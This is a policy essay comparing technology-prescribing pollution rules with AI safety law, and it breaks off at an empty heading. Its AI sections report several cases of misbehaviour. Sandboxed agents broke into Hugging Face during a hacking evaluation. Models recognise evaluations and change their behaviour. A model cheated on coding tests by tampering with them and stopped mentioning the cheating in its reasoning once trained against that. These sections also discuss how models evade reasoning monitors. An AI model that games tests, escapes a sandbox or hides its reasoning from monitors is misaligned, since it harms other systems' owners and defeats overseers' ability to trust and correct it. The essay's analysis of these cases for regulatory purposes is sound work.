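Technology-based standards can do two different kinds of harm, which critics often confuse. A rule can stop firms from using a better method, or make them pay for the prescribed one as well. The 1979 rule for coal plants had this effect on coal cleaning, because a plant that burned cleaned coal still needed a scrubber. A rule can also allow every method but be so old that firms gain nothing by improving. Under the 1982 pond limits, any plant could have installed chemical treatment, and some did, but the limits gave the others no reason to.

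An old limit gives little reason to innovate partly because it is cheap to meet. If the limit in the earlier example required a cut of 10 tonnes instead of 50, meeting it would cost 100 a year, and the new method would save 37.5 instead of 937.5.

If inventors ignore wastewater treatment while the limits are 30 years old, the cause may be the age of the limits rather than their basis in technology. A limit based on how much pollution a river can absorb would have the same problem if nobody updated it. A pollution charge would hold up somewhat better, because firms would still save money on every tonne they cut, but a charge fixed in dollars in 1982 would have lost more than half its value to inflation by 2015.

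The best way to tell the harms apart is to look at what the more advanced firms did. If some plants under a rule openly use a better method and meet their limits without also buying the standard equipment, the rule is not blocking that method. By this test, the water rules did little to block better methods, though permit delays and vendor guarantees may have favoured familiar equipment.

The two harms also need different remedies. If a rule blocks a method, regulators can set a numeric limit instead of naming a device, or let firms prove that an alternative works as well. The Clean Water Act also has an extension for innovative technology, but extra time does little for a plant that already meets its limit. If a rule is simply out of date, someone has to tighten it or put a price on the remaining pollution.

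Voluntary programmes are another option, and EPA tried one with dentists, who can buy separators that catch the mercury from old fillings before it goes down the drain. In 2008 the agency decided against requiring dentists to control this mercury and agreed to work with the American Dental Association and state agencies on the programme instead. Two years later it reviewed progress, found the programme ineffective, and started work on a rule.

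## Waivers and approvals for methods the rule did not foresee

A rule that blocks a better method does less harm if the law lets companies seek a waiver or approval to use it. Congress wrote such provisions into both Acts in the 1970s, but companies hardly used the ones meant for new inventions. The 2024 methane rule for oil and gas sites has its own approval process, through which EPA approved sixteen methods in nine months.

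### Three exits from the 1970s

Section 111(j) of the Clean Air Act lets EPA waive the limits for a new plant whose owner wants to try an innovative system. Section 301(k) of the Clean Water Act gives an existing plant more time to meet BAT with an innovative process. Where EPA has prescribed equipment or a work practice under section 111(h) of the Clean Air Act, the owner can seek approval for an "alternative means of emission limitation" instead.

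| | Waiver, 111(j) | Extension, 301(k) | Alternative means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | Owner of a planned new plant | Existing discharger | Anyone |
| What they must show | The system is not yet "adequately demonstrated" but will probably cut emissions more than the standard, or as much at lower cost, without unreasonable risk | The system will probably cut discharges by significantly more, or cost significantly less, and could work across the industry | The method cuts emissions at least as much as the prescribed one |
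| Who decides | EPA, after public notice and with the state governor's consent | EPA or the state | EPA, after public notice |
| What they get | At most seven years from approval or four from start-up, whichever ends first | Up to two more years | Use of the method while the rule lasts |
| If the method fails | Up to three years to meet the normal limit | The normal limit applies from the extended date | The owner goes back to the prescribed method |

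The waiver protects an owner from penalties, but an owner whose untried device fails still has to buy the standard equipment. In the first section's example, trying the device therefore still makes sense only if the chance of failure is below one in six. The owner also has to persuade EPA that the device is unproven and that it will work.

The water extension is worth even less. Delaying a $50 million treatment system by two years saves about $4.6 million at 5% interest, and the company has to develop something new to qualify for the extension.

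### How often companies used them

*Barriers to Environmental Technology Innovation and Use* (Swift 1998) cites a 1980 study of the Clean Air Act waivers, which found that few companies applied, EPA approved only one waiver in the first three years, and past applicants were reluctant to try again. A 1985 article by Nicholas Ashford and colleagues reported similar results for the water extension. Swift blames delay, vague definitions of innovation, and having the same overworked officials handle both waivers and ordinary permits.

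Federal regulations list a few waivers under section 111(j), including one for a coal-cleaning system at the Homer City power plant in Pennsylvania and others for General Motors paint lines. The 1979 scrubber rule had made coal cleaning nearly worthless to new plants, and a waiver for one plant could not restore the market.

EPA also tried setting looser limits for particular technologies in advance. A rule reprinted by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2023) let a power plant burning a type of chemically cleaned coal apply for a demonstration permit that required an 80% cut in sulphur dioxide, while an ordinary new plant burning dirty coal had to cut up to 90%. Applicants knew exactly what they would get, an improvement on section 111(j). But the fuel cost too much, and the looser limit did not make it commercially important.

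Companies have had more success with alternative means of emission limitation, though EPA announces each decision separately and a full count is hard to find. One group of approvals was for ground flares, rows of burners that destroy waste gas at chemical plants. Gas left these burners faster than an EPA rule allowed. EPA approved several of the flares in 2015 and published a standard set of conditions in 2016, so later applicants could follow the earlier cases.

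EPA also approves alternative ways of measuring pollution, and its running list of approvals goes back to 1988. EPA's *Recent Postings of Broadly Applicable Alternative Test Methods* (2018) lists three approvals for 2017, and later notices list ten for 2018, five for 2022 and three for 2024. Any plant that a notice covers can use the method without a new application. But under the rules for hazardous air pollutants, a plant that switches must keep using the new method until a regulator lets it stop.

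### What EPA's advisers said about permits

In the early 1990s the Technology Innovation and Economics Committee, a group of outside advisers, studied why companies were slow to adopt new environmental technology. The committee accepted that most standards set a numerical limit and let companies choose how to meet it. But according to Swift, it found that these standards have "a strong tendency to lock in the technology" that EPA uses to show the limit is achievable. The committee also blamed slow, uncertain permits for unfamiliar equipment and the lack of protection for companies whose equipment failed.

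Swift's clearest example is large bakeries, whose ovens release ethanol from the dough. EPA had concluded that only the catalytic oxidiser could reasonably achieve the required cut of at least 80%. A cheaper heat exchanger fell a few percentage points short. The bakers offered to more than make up the difference by cutting emissions from their delivery vehicles, but the rule did not allow it.

The official test also read too high in the damp air from ovens, so the supplier had to persuade each state to accept both the device and a different test. Persuading the permit agency took longer than persuading the customer, and approval in Maryland did not apply in other states. EPA's list of alternative tests includes one from 1997 for bakery ovens, which may have removed part of this obstacle.

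Investors gave Swift similar reasons for leaving the field. Venture capital for environmental technology rose from $120 million in 1988 to $200 million in 1990, then fell to $30 million in 1996. Permits cannot fully explain the fall, since companies faced much the same permit system in 1990, when investment peaked. Investors may also have lost interest once the wave of new environmental laws had ended.

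Swift compares this with medicines. A new drug cost more than $100 million and took ten years to get through American approval, but its maker could then sell it across about 80% of the world market. Investors evidently accept a slow and expensive approval if they need only one.

### The Yorktown refinery

Starting in 1989, Amoco and EPA jointly studied the oil company's refinery at Yorktown, Virginia, measuring its pollution and comparing ways to reduce it. A federal rule on benzene, which causes cancer, required Amoco to spend about $31 million on controlling vapours from the refinery's waste water. The dock where ships loaded fuel released roughly five times as much pollution, and Amoco could have controlled it for about $6 million, but no rule covered it. The study estimated that if the refinery could choose its own projects, it could achieve nearly all the required reductions for about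 a quarter of the cost.

None of the three exits would have helped, because they let a company control the same source in a different way, but not leave one source alone and clean up another instead. The bakers had the same problem with their vans.

Still, the study does not show that rules should let companies choose freely. It covers one refinery, and Amoco had an interest in the result. A ton of general fuel vapour at the dock is also less dangerous than a ton of benzene, so comparing projects by total tons overstates the benefits of the cheaper ones. EPA could also have regulated the dock, as it did for large marine terminals in 1995. The study is better evidence that EPA regulated the wrong source than that it locked in the wrong device.

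### From the sniffer to the infrared camera

Refineries leak from valves, pumps and pipe joints. No one can route these leaks through a stack, so EPA prescribed a way of looking for them. Under Method 21, which dates from 1983, a technician holds the probe of a portable gas detector against each component and records the concentration. If the reading exceeds a threshold, originally 10,000 parts per million for most components, the refinery must repair the leak.

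A large refinery can have more than 100,000 components. At 500 a day, one round of checks takes 200 working days, most of them spent on components that do not leak. A 1997 industry analysis found that about 0.1% of components caused around 90% of the emissions that repairs could prevent. The probe also measures concentration rather than the amount escaping, so it is poor at identifying the largest leaks.

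An infrared camera shows escaping gas as a dark or bright cloud, and an operator can scan many components at once. It misses small leaks that the probe would catch, but finds big ones sooner. EPA proposed allowing cameras in 2006 and allowed them in December 2008. A refinery that switched had to survey with the camera every one to two months, depending on the camera's sensitivity, and still check its components with the probe once a year.

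The yearly check limited the saving, because a refinery that bought cameras still had to keep its probes, technicians and records. EPA had a reason to require the check, since without it a refinery might never find its small leaks. But for most purposes the check made cameras an addition to the old method, which gave refineries little reason to switch.

In 2016 EPA made the camera the standard method for finding leaks at new oil and gas well sites and kept the probe as an alternative. The camera had been proposed as an exception about ten years earlier. Companies with sensors on aircraft, drones and towers then had to show that their sensors could match the camera.

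### The 2024 methane rule

The 2024 rule made that easier by stating in advance what a new method must achieve. At sites that would otherwise need a camera survey every quarter, the required frequency depends on the smallest leak the method reliably finds, on a scale given in EPA's *Guideline Document For Alternative Test Method Requests* (2026).

| Smallest leak the method reliably finds (kilograms of methane an hour) | How often the operator must screen the site |
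|---|---|
| 1 | Every three months |
| 2 | Every two months |
| 5 | Every month |
| 10 | Every two months, plus camera surveys |
| 15 | Every month, plus camera surveys |

The scale lets a less sensitive method qualify if the operator uses it more often. A leak of 5 kilograms an hour releases about 11 tonnes in three months but less than 4 tonnes in one month. For the first two years, EPA also accepted a threshold of 3 kilograms an hour for quarterly screening, which gave suppliers time to improve.

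Either an operator or the company that makes the technology can apply. The applicant must use field data and controlled tests to show that the method detects 90% of leaks above its threshold. EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) Methane Alternative Test Methods* (2026) explains that the agency does no testing and sets no testing protocol, so the applicant pays for the tests and faces some uncertainty about how much evidence will be enough. Once EPA approves a method for general use, operators need only notify the agency before using it.

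EPA has 270 days to decide, and if it misses the deadline, the method receives conditional approval. The guide is inconsistent about when the 270 days start. One passage includes the 90 days for checking that the application is complete, while another starts counting after that check. According to the guide, applicants often withdraw when a review will overrun to avoid a rejection, so the provision for conditional approval protects them less than it seems to.

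Operators risk little if a method turns out not to work. EPA can revoke the approval, but surveys already done with the method still count, and the operator then switches to another method or back to the camera. A revocation could ruin the supplier, however.

EPA's *Oil and Gas Alternative Test Methods* lists sixteen approvals between 2 January and 2 October 2025. Fifteen were for periodic screening. Eight of those were only for thresholds of 5 kilograms or more, so a single threshold of 1 kilogram would have excluded them. The sixteenth was an airborne system for finding very large leaks.

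Where the application and approval dates are both public, approvals have come within the limit. Earthview, a Texas company, applied on 3 February 2025 and received approval 239 days later. The Spanish company SENSIA waited 260 days for approval of a camera system that uses machine learning to spot gas in video, judging by the dates in the approval letter from the head of EPA's air office (Szabo, 2026).

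Approvals then slowed. SENSIA received the seventeenth in June 2026 and the eighteenth, for another of its cameras, on 19 August, according to EPA's *Oil and Natural Gas Advanced Methane Technology Alternative Test Method* (2026). The companies with the most evidence may have applied first, or suppliers may have lost interest as the rule's future became doubtful. EPA removes rejected and withdrawn applications from its website, so outsiders cannot use the public record to tell which explanation is right or to calculate a success rate.

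The rule has a separate path for continuous monitoring, but none of the eighteen approvals used it. A continuous system must measure a site's total emissions, detect an increase of 0.4 kilograms an hour and work at least 90% of the time. One approved product is called the Canary X Continuous Methane Monitoring System, but EPA approved it for periodic screening. Suppliers apparently found it sufficient to meet the less demanding standard for periodic screening.

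### What the 2026 proposal would change

On 29 October 2026, EPA proposed a broad revision of the methane rule. National Law Review's *EPA Proposes Comprehensive Revisions to Biden-Era Oil and Natural Gas* reports that the proposal would keep the rule's basic structure and let operators combine several monitoring techniques in one leak survey. This would help new methods because an operator could use a sensor for part of a site and a camera for the rest.

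But the proposal would shrink the market for these methods. Either low-producing wells or wells in conventional rock formations would face lighter leak-detection requirements. EPA would also abolish the Super Emitter Program, under which approved outsiders report very large leaks. It had already postponed the programme to January 2027, according to National Law Review's *EPA’s Second OOOOb/c Proposal*. The one airborne system approved for the programme would lose its legal purpose.

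Meanwhile, the 2024 rule stays in force, though EPA has delayed several deadlines. Environmental groups have challenged the delays, and Duane Morris' *EPA's Second Round Of Methane Rollbacks* (2026) says the judges sounded sceptical of EPA's reasons at a hearing on 14 October. Comments close on 16 December, according to EPA's *2026 Actions to Reduce Burden on the Oil and Natural Gas Industry*.

### Which exits get used

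The methane rule's process for approving alternative methods has led to far more approvals than the waivers did, and three differences probably matter most. Applicants know the target before they spend money on tests. A supplier can apply once and sell to operators across the country, whereas the bakery supplier had to start again in each state. A failed method also costs the operator little.

The last difference comes as much from the technology as from the law. An operator can change its leak survey method next quarter, but a power company that has built the wrong equipment is stuck with it. Even with a clear target and a firm deadline, a section 111(j) waiver might have attracted few power companies unless someone had also shared the cost of failure. Many companies also already had sensors to sell when the methane rule came out.

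The rule requires that an applicant's technology already be on sale or in use within an operator's own business, and that someone have used it to measure methane in the oil and gas industry. The approval route therefore speeds up the adoption of existing inventions, but an inventor with a prototype needs a customer willing to try it before EPA will consider it.

Approval can also hold back later improvements. Both of Szabo's 2026 letters to SENSIA require EPA to review any major change to the detection algorithm before anyone uses it in the field. If EPA considers a revision significant, the supplier must submit it as a new method, which starts a new review of up to 270 days. A company that could improve its software every month has a reason to save its changes for one large update, or to leave the approved version unchanged.

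## AI rules that name a safety technique

Few AI laws name a safety method, so few could affect one the way the 1979 scrubber rule affected coal cleaning. Most laws in place in December 2026 set procedures. Developers must publish a safety plan, follow it, report accidents and, in Illinois from 2028, pay an outside auditor to check compliance. A few laws set an outcome, such as requiring that software be able to recognise AI-generated pictures. Most rules that name a technique concern labels on content, and others are bills that Congress has not passed.

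The table sorts the main instruments. Several American laws go by their bill numbers, such as SB 53.

| Instrument | Legal force | What it asks for | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duty to mark AI-generated content | Binding from August 2026 | Machine-readable marks that others can detect | Outcome |
| EU code of practice on marking | Voluntary | Practical steps to meet that duty | Method |
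| China's labelling measures | Binding from September 2025 | A hidden label in the file's metadata | Method |
| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable models | Binding from August 2025 | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing, and control of risks | Broad method, plus procedure |
| EU safety and security code | Voluntary | A framework, risk assessments and a report to the regulator | Procedure |
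| California SB 53 | Binding from January 2026 | A published framework that the developer must follow | Procedure |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Procedure |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding in stages, 2027–28 | Much the same, plus a yearly audit | Procedure |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | Rules on who may audit AI | Procedure |
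| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Procedure |

### Marks on AI-generated content

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies whose systems generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The article does not name a technique, and the Act's preamble mentions watermarks, metadata and cryptographic methods only as examples. The rule is closest to a performance standard, but it sets no numerical threshold, so a company whose marks survive 60% of ordinary edits and one whose marks survive 95% could both claim to comply.

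The detail is in a code of practice written by independent experts, according to Munch (2026) in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission published it on 10 June 2026, less than eight weeks before the duty began to apply. Its first draft, from December 2025, started from the premise that no single marking technique was good enough, and asked companies to combine metadata with an invisible watermark. The code is voluntary, but Jones Day, in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance, so it works rather like a reference technology.

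China's government went further. Since September 2025, its rules have required providers to put a hidden label in the file's metadata and have encouraged them to add watermarks. Metadata is easy to add and check, but a screenshot removes it. A Chinese company that developed a watermark that was much harder to remove would still have to include the metadata label. California's AI Transparency Act instead sets an outcome for large providers, whose hidden disclosures in image, video and sound files must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", again as far as is technically feasible.

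### Developers of the largest models

The EU has the most specific binding rule for powerful models. Article 55 of the AI Act requires their developers to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The article names a technique but describes it so broadly that nearly any serious test programme would qualify.

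The safety and security chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, explains how to comply through ten commitments, nearly all about procedure. Before release, a developer gives the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and the reasons for considering them acceptable. This report resembles a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The chapter lists possible safeguards, such as filtering training data, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, releasing it in stages, and using methods that make its written reasoning transparent. None of these is compulsory, and the chapter allows for other means of reaching equal or better safety.

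American states leave even more to the developer. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a framework describing their approach to ten matters, including the thresholds at which they consider a model dangerous, the safeguards they then apply, their use of outside assessors and their protection of unreleased models from theft. The law does not specify any of these thresholds or safeguards.

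The law does require a company to follow its own framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a filter on every conversation about dangerous viruses. Dropping the filter without changing the framework would break the law. But the developer can replace the filter with something better or worse if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. It does not need anyone's approval, unlike the supplier of a new methane sensor. The weakness is that a company can limit its obligations by promising little.

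In 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was an outcome standard, though a vague one. Lawmakers removed it when they amended the Act in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as using the same core template.

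### Audits of a company's own promises

Illinois added the first compulsory audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must explain every deviation, and the developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days. Penalties are up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one.

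Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. That is true in a limited sense, since an auditor can confirm that a company ran all the tests in its framework even if the tests are poor. The law refers auditors to generally accepted standards and best practices, but the profession has hardly begun to write any for AI safety. Once it does, auditors may expect every developer to use the same few techniques, even though the legislature did not choose any.

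An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have had a new state commission publish minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has no commission. Instead, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations". Each applicant proposes the benchmarks, technologies and methods it would use. The agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria and must then review them regularly.

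Nobody has to hire one of these organisations. But if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law counts as relevant evidence, though it does not decide the case. Developers may therefore favour whichever methods the designated organisations use. The companion law, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors and, from 2029, bars unregistered auditors from doing the audits it covers. The law regulates auditors' independence and honesty, and its official summary does not mention test methods.

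The White House accord of 29 September 2026 follows the same pattern but has no legal force. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers: controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord also includes one outcome, that models should not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it neither sets detailed standards for what auditors must test nor names the auditors. The article suggests that a full list of prescribed safeguards could quickly become obsolete. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises the accord for letting companies choose their own auditors without a government licence.

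The companies have since agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of December 2026 and minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that they will also meet regularly to establish standards, which may raise antitrust concerns. If six companies settle on the same tests, auditors and courts could come to treat those tests as the norm.

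### Bills that would go further

Some bills in Congress are more prescriptive. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. The bill would let companies choose how to build the shutdown capability, subject to rules that the Department of Homeland Security would write within 90 days.

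The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. But the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. The break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill probably would not have covered it.

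The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would make one technique, government review before release, compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that developers would have to let the National Security Agency examine a covered model for up to 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and would generally have to adopt its recommendations. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, much as under EPA's methane rule. Giving the government early access is currently voluntary under an executive order of June 2026.

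The FRONTIER Act stays closer to the state laws, requiring a published framework and a yearly audit. But a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) says each framework would have to meet federal minimum requirements and incorporate widely accepted methods. This could bring particular techniques into law later. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, is rewriting it to add audits of AI systems that help build new models. All three bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless it passes them first. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on the most capable models, though divided government makes the timing uncertain.

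### Watermarking

Watermarking is the most developed of the techniques lawmakers have considered, and its limits are the best understood. A common method for text uses a secret key to split the vocabulary in half before each word and makes the model slightly favour one half. Anyone with the key can count the favoured words. An ordinary 200-word text contains about 100 of them, typically varying by 7 either way, so chance cannot plausibly explain a count of 150.

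If someone rewrites the text until only 115 favoured words remain, a detector that still flagged it would also wrongly flag about one in sixty human texts, which would affect many writers. Short texts have the same problem. In a 25-word message where three-quarters of the words are favoured, the excess is only two and a half times the typical variation.

Companies can use watermarks at scale. Google DeepMind researchers reported in *Nature* in 2024 that they had tested one on nearly 20 million answers from the company's chatbot without any noticeable loss of quality. Watermarks are weaker against deliberate removal. Kassis and Hengartner (2025) built *UnMarker*, an attack on image watermarks that needs no access to the detector. Against the toughest designs, which alter the structure of the picture, it reduced the best detection rate to 43%. So a watermark will probably identify most pictures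 from people who don't try to remove it, and far fewer from those who do.

### Testing capabilities before release

Developers routinely test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a weapon or breaking into computers. It is much easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, because a better prompt or better tools might bring out an ability the test missed. Two companies can therefore report different results for equally capable models if one puts more effort into testing.

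Models can also often tell when someone is testing them. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which was which. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a simple human baseline. A model that recognises a test may behave better, or perform worse, than it would with real users.

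The Hugging Face break-in showed that a safety test can itself cause harm, since it happened during one of OpenAI's own evaluations of hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. A legal duty to run such tests would need to cover how securely developers run them, and none of the state laws spells this out.

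Outside testers also depend on the companies they examine. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. McNerney's office, reports that METR's investigation used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family as the ones that took part in the attack. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He may be right, but the argument also supports the American AI Security Act, which he sponsored.

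### Monitoring a model's written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or a second model can check it for signs of misbehavior. Monitoring this reasoning is the newest and least settled of the three techniques. In 2025 OpenAI researchers tested it on a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by tampering with the tests. A monitor that read the reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while one that had access only to the model's actions caught 60%.

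Baker and colleagues' *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* also found that a model trained to avoid reasoning that mentioned cheating kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. A developer that tries to make a model's reasoning look harmless can therefore destroy the evidence that made the reasoning useful.

A model's written reasoning can also leave things out without any such training. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic slipped hints into questions and looked at cases where a model had changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The questions were fairly easy, and a model may have to write more down when the task is hard. Even so, reasoning that shows no sign of a problem is weak evidence that there isn't one.

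In July 2025 *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper by researchers from several leading laboratories, called monitoring a model's written reasoning a "fragile" opportunity, because changes in how companies train models could remove it. In December OpenAI researchers found that most leading models were fairly easy to monitor and that the company's reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, had not reduced monitorability much. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its newest model had become less monitorable. If a legislature had relied on the December results and required developers to monitor written reasoning, the required safeguard would have weakened within a year.

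### How quickly safety methods change

Other safeguards have improved just as quickly. In early 2025 Anthropic described classifiers, separate models that screen conversations for requests about chemical and biological weapons. The classifiers blocked most attempts to get round the model's safety training, but they needed 23.7% more computing power and caused the model to refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. About a year later Anthropic described a redesigned system that refused 0.05% of ordinary requests and needed much less computing power. Both sets of figures are Anthropic's own. A rule requiring the first design would have kept developers on a system that used more computing power and refused more ordinary requests.

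AI systems may speed this up further. In August 2026 Anthropic published work on automated alignment research, which uses AI models to develop and test ways of making AI models safe. It is unclear how much this will add, partly because people still have to check the results, and a method that a model finds quickly may fail in ways that take longer to discover.

Legal timetables are slower. Illinois developers will face their first mandatory audits in 2028. California's criteria for verification organisations are due the same year, and its register of auditors opens in 2029. SB 53 requires developers to review their frameworks every year, which is probably often enough to adopt something like the new classifiers. EPA has often taken far longer than a year to update its pollution limits.

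## Which findings carry over to AI safety techniques

Several scholars have argued that AI laws should not name techniques, or at least not yet. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, recommend management-based regulation, under which each company must identify the risks of its own systems, write a plan to control them and keep the plan up to date. They think AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for a regulator to set one design or test that suits every use. A ban on using race as an input, for example, would not stop a model from using postcode as a proxy for race, and might keep its developer from detecting the discrimination.

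Coglianese and Crum cite evidence that state laws requiring factories to plan how to prevent pollution reduced toxic air releases, and that compulsory safety plans at food companies reduced illness. Those studies measured harm, so we can't tell from them whether planning rules lead to better methods. Coglianese and Crum also accept narrow prescriptions where both the risk and the remedy are clear, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis line details when a user asks how to harm themselves.

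In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues recommend starting with broad duties, such as keeping risk to an acceptable level, and adding specific rules as good practice emerges. They say detailed rules might be preferable if adequate safety measures already exist, if people outside the leading companies can invent such measures about as well as the companies can, and if legal certainty is a priority. They thought these conditions did not hold at the time.

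Others want more detail. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) rates countries highest on this point for comprehensive standards with detailed technical requirements, and low for vague standards that leave the details for later. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo argue for protecting one useful property, the readability of a model's written reasoning. The evidence from pollution rules bears on these disagreements only where the conditions behind it also hold for AI.

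### What regulators can measure

The sulphur dioxide market depended on a monitor in every smokestack, but no comparable instrument measures the harm an AI model might do. Coglianese and Crum point out that the harmful outputs of a general-purpose model may be too numerous to list, hard to define or impossible for an outsider to observe.

Rare failures are especially hard to measure by testing. If a developer sends a model 10,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. If users sent a million such requests a year, the model might answer as many as about 300 of them. Even that estimate assumes the test requests resemble real ones.

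A developer can more easily measure how well a safeguard works. Schuett and colleagues suggest that standards bodies could require a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposes that developers report the share of harmful behaviour their monitors miss in standardised tests.

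Environmental regulators faced a similar problem with leaking valves, and EPA's methane rule addressed it by setting a target for leak detection. AI safeguards are more like leak detection than scrubbers, so the methane rule is probably a better model for them than the sulphur limits.

Some AI models can often recognise a test, although nobody designed them to, and may behave differently as a result. Pollution-control equipment doesn't do this on its own. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised an emissions test. Davies and Bearman add that a model can score well on measures of how readable and honest its reasoning is and still evade a monitor. A numerical limit for AI safeguards would therefore mean much less than a limit on sulphur dioxide emissions.

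### Liability as the nearest thing to a price

A government can't charge companies for each unit of risk they create if it can't measure that risk. The closest substitute is to make companies pay for harm after it happens. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) favours a liability system over the EU's approach, and notes that societies have restricted a technology's development in advance only in exceptional cases, such as nuclear technology and human cloning.

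Liability's effect on innovation depends on the kind of liability. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explains that under a negligence standard a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it may have to pay even if it took every precaution. Negligence therefore works somewhat like a fixed limit, and strict liability somewhat like a charge.

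Suppose a developer's safeguards leave a 2% chance each year of an accident that costs other people $5 billion. A better safeguard would halve that chance but cost an extra $10 million a year.

| Legal rule | Expected yearly saving in damages | Does the better safeguard pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if courts accept the old safeguard as reasonable care | None | No |
| Strict liability, if the developer can pay in full | $50 million | Yes |
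| Strict liability, if the developer can pay at most $500 million | $5 million | No |

The largest developers could pay $5 billion, but the worst accidents that people worry about could cost more than any company is worth. Liability therefore gives developers the least incentive, relative to the harm, to prevent the worst accidents.

Liability can also favour familiar techniques. Courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, according to Lawfare. A developer that replaces a customary safeguard with a new one therefore takes a legal risk, as a power company did when it bought an untried scrubber. But following customary practice doesn't fully protect a developer. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that American courts ask whether a practice was reasonable, not merely whether it was common.

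### Cheaper safeguards or better ones

Popp found that inventions from before the permit market made scrubbers cheaper to run but hardly increased how much sulphur dioxide they removed. A law that required developers to screen conversations with a classifier would probably steer effort the same way. Running a model with Anthropic's first classifiers took 23.7% more computing power, so a company that spends $1 billion a year on running its models would pay about $237 million a year for them. Under the law, the company would save almost $120 million a year by using a design that needed half as much computing, but nothing by using one that caught twice as many attacks.

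The 1979 scrubber rule specified a removal rate, so a power company couldn't comply with a scrubber that barely worked. A law that requires a classifier without specifying what it must catch could have worse results, because a developer can save money by running a weaker one. Schuett and colleagues warn that detailed rules can lead to this kind of box-ticking.

The prediction assumes that companies have no other reason to improve the safeguard. That was nearly true of power companies, since electricity is the same whether or not the plant scrubs its exhaust. AI customers care about some safety failures, so a model that cheats on programming tasks will lose business. But they gain little from a model that is harder to misuse for making a virus. The scrubber pattern is therefore most likely for safeguards against misuse that harms people other than the customer.

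Safety can also depend on making safeguards cheaper. Delaney and colleagues use the term "monitorability tax" for what it costs a developer to keep a model's reasoning readable. If models can reason as well and more cheaply in a form that people can't read, competition will push developers towards it. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, by one of Delaney's co-authors, calls on researchers to find ways to lower this cost. A rule that gave developers a reason to lower it would be useful even if it never made monitoring more accurate.

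### Who invents the safeguards

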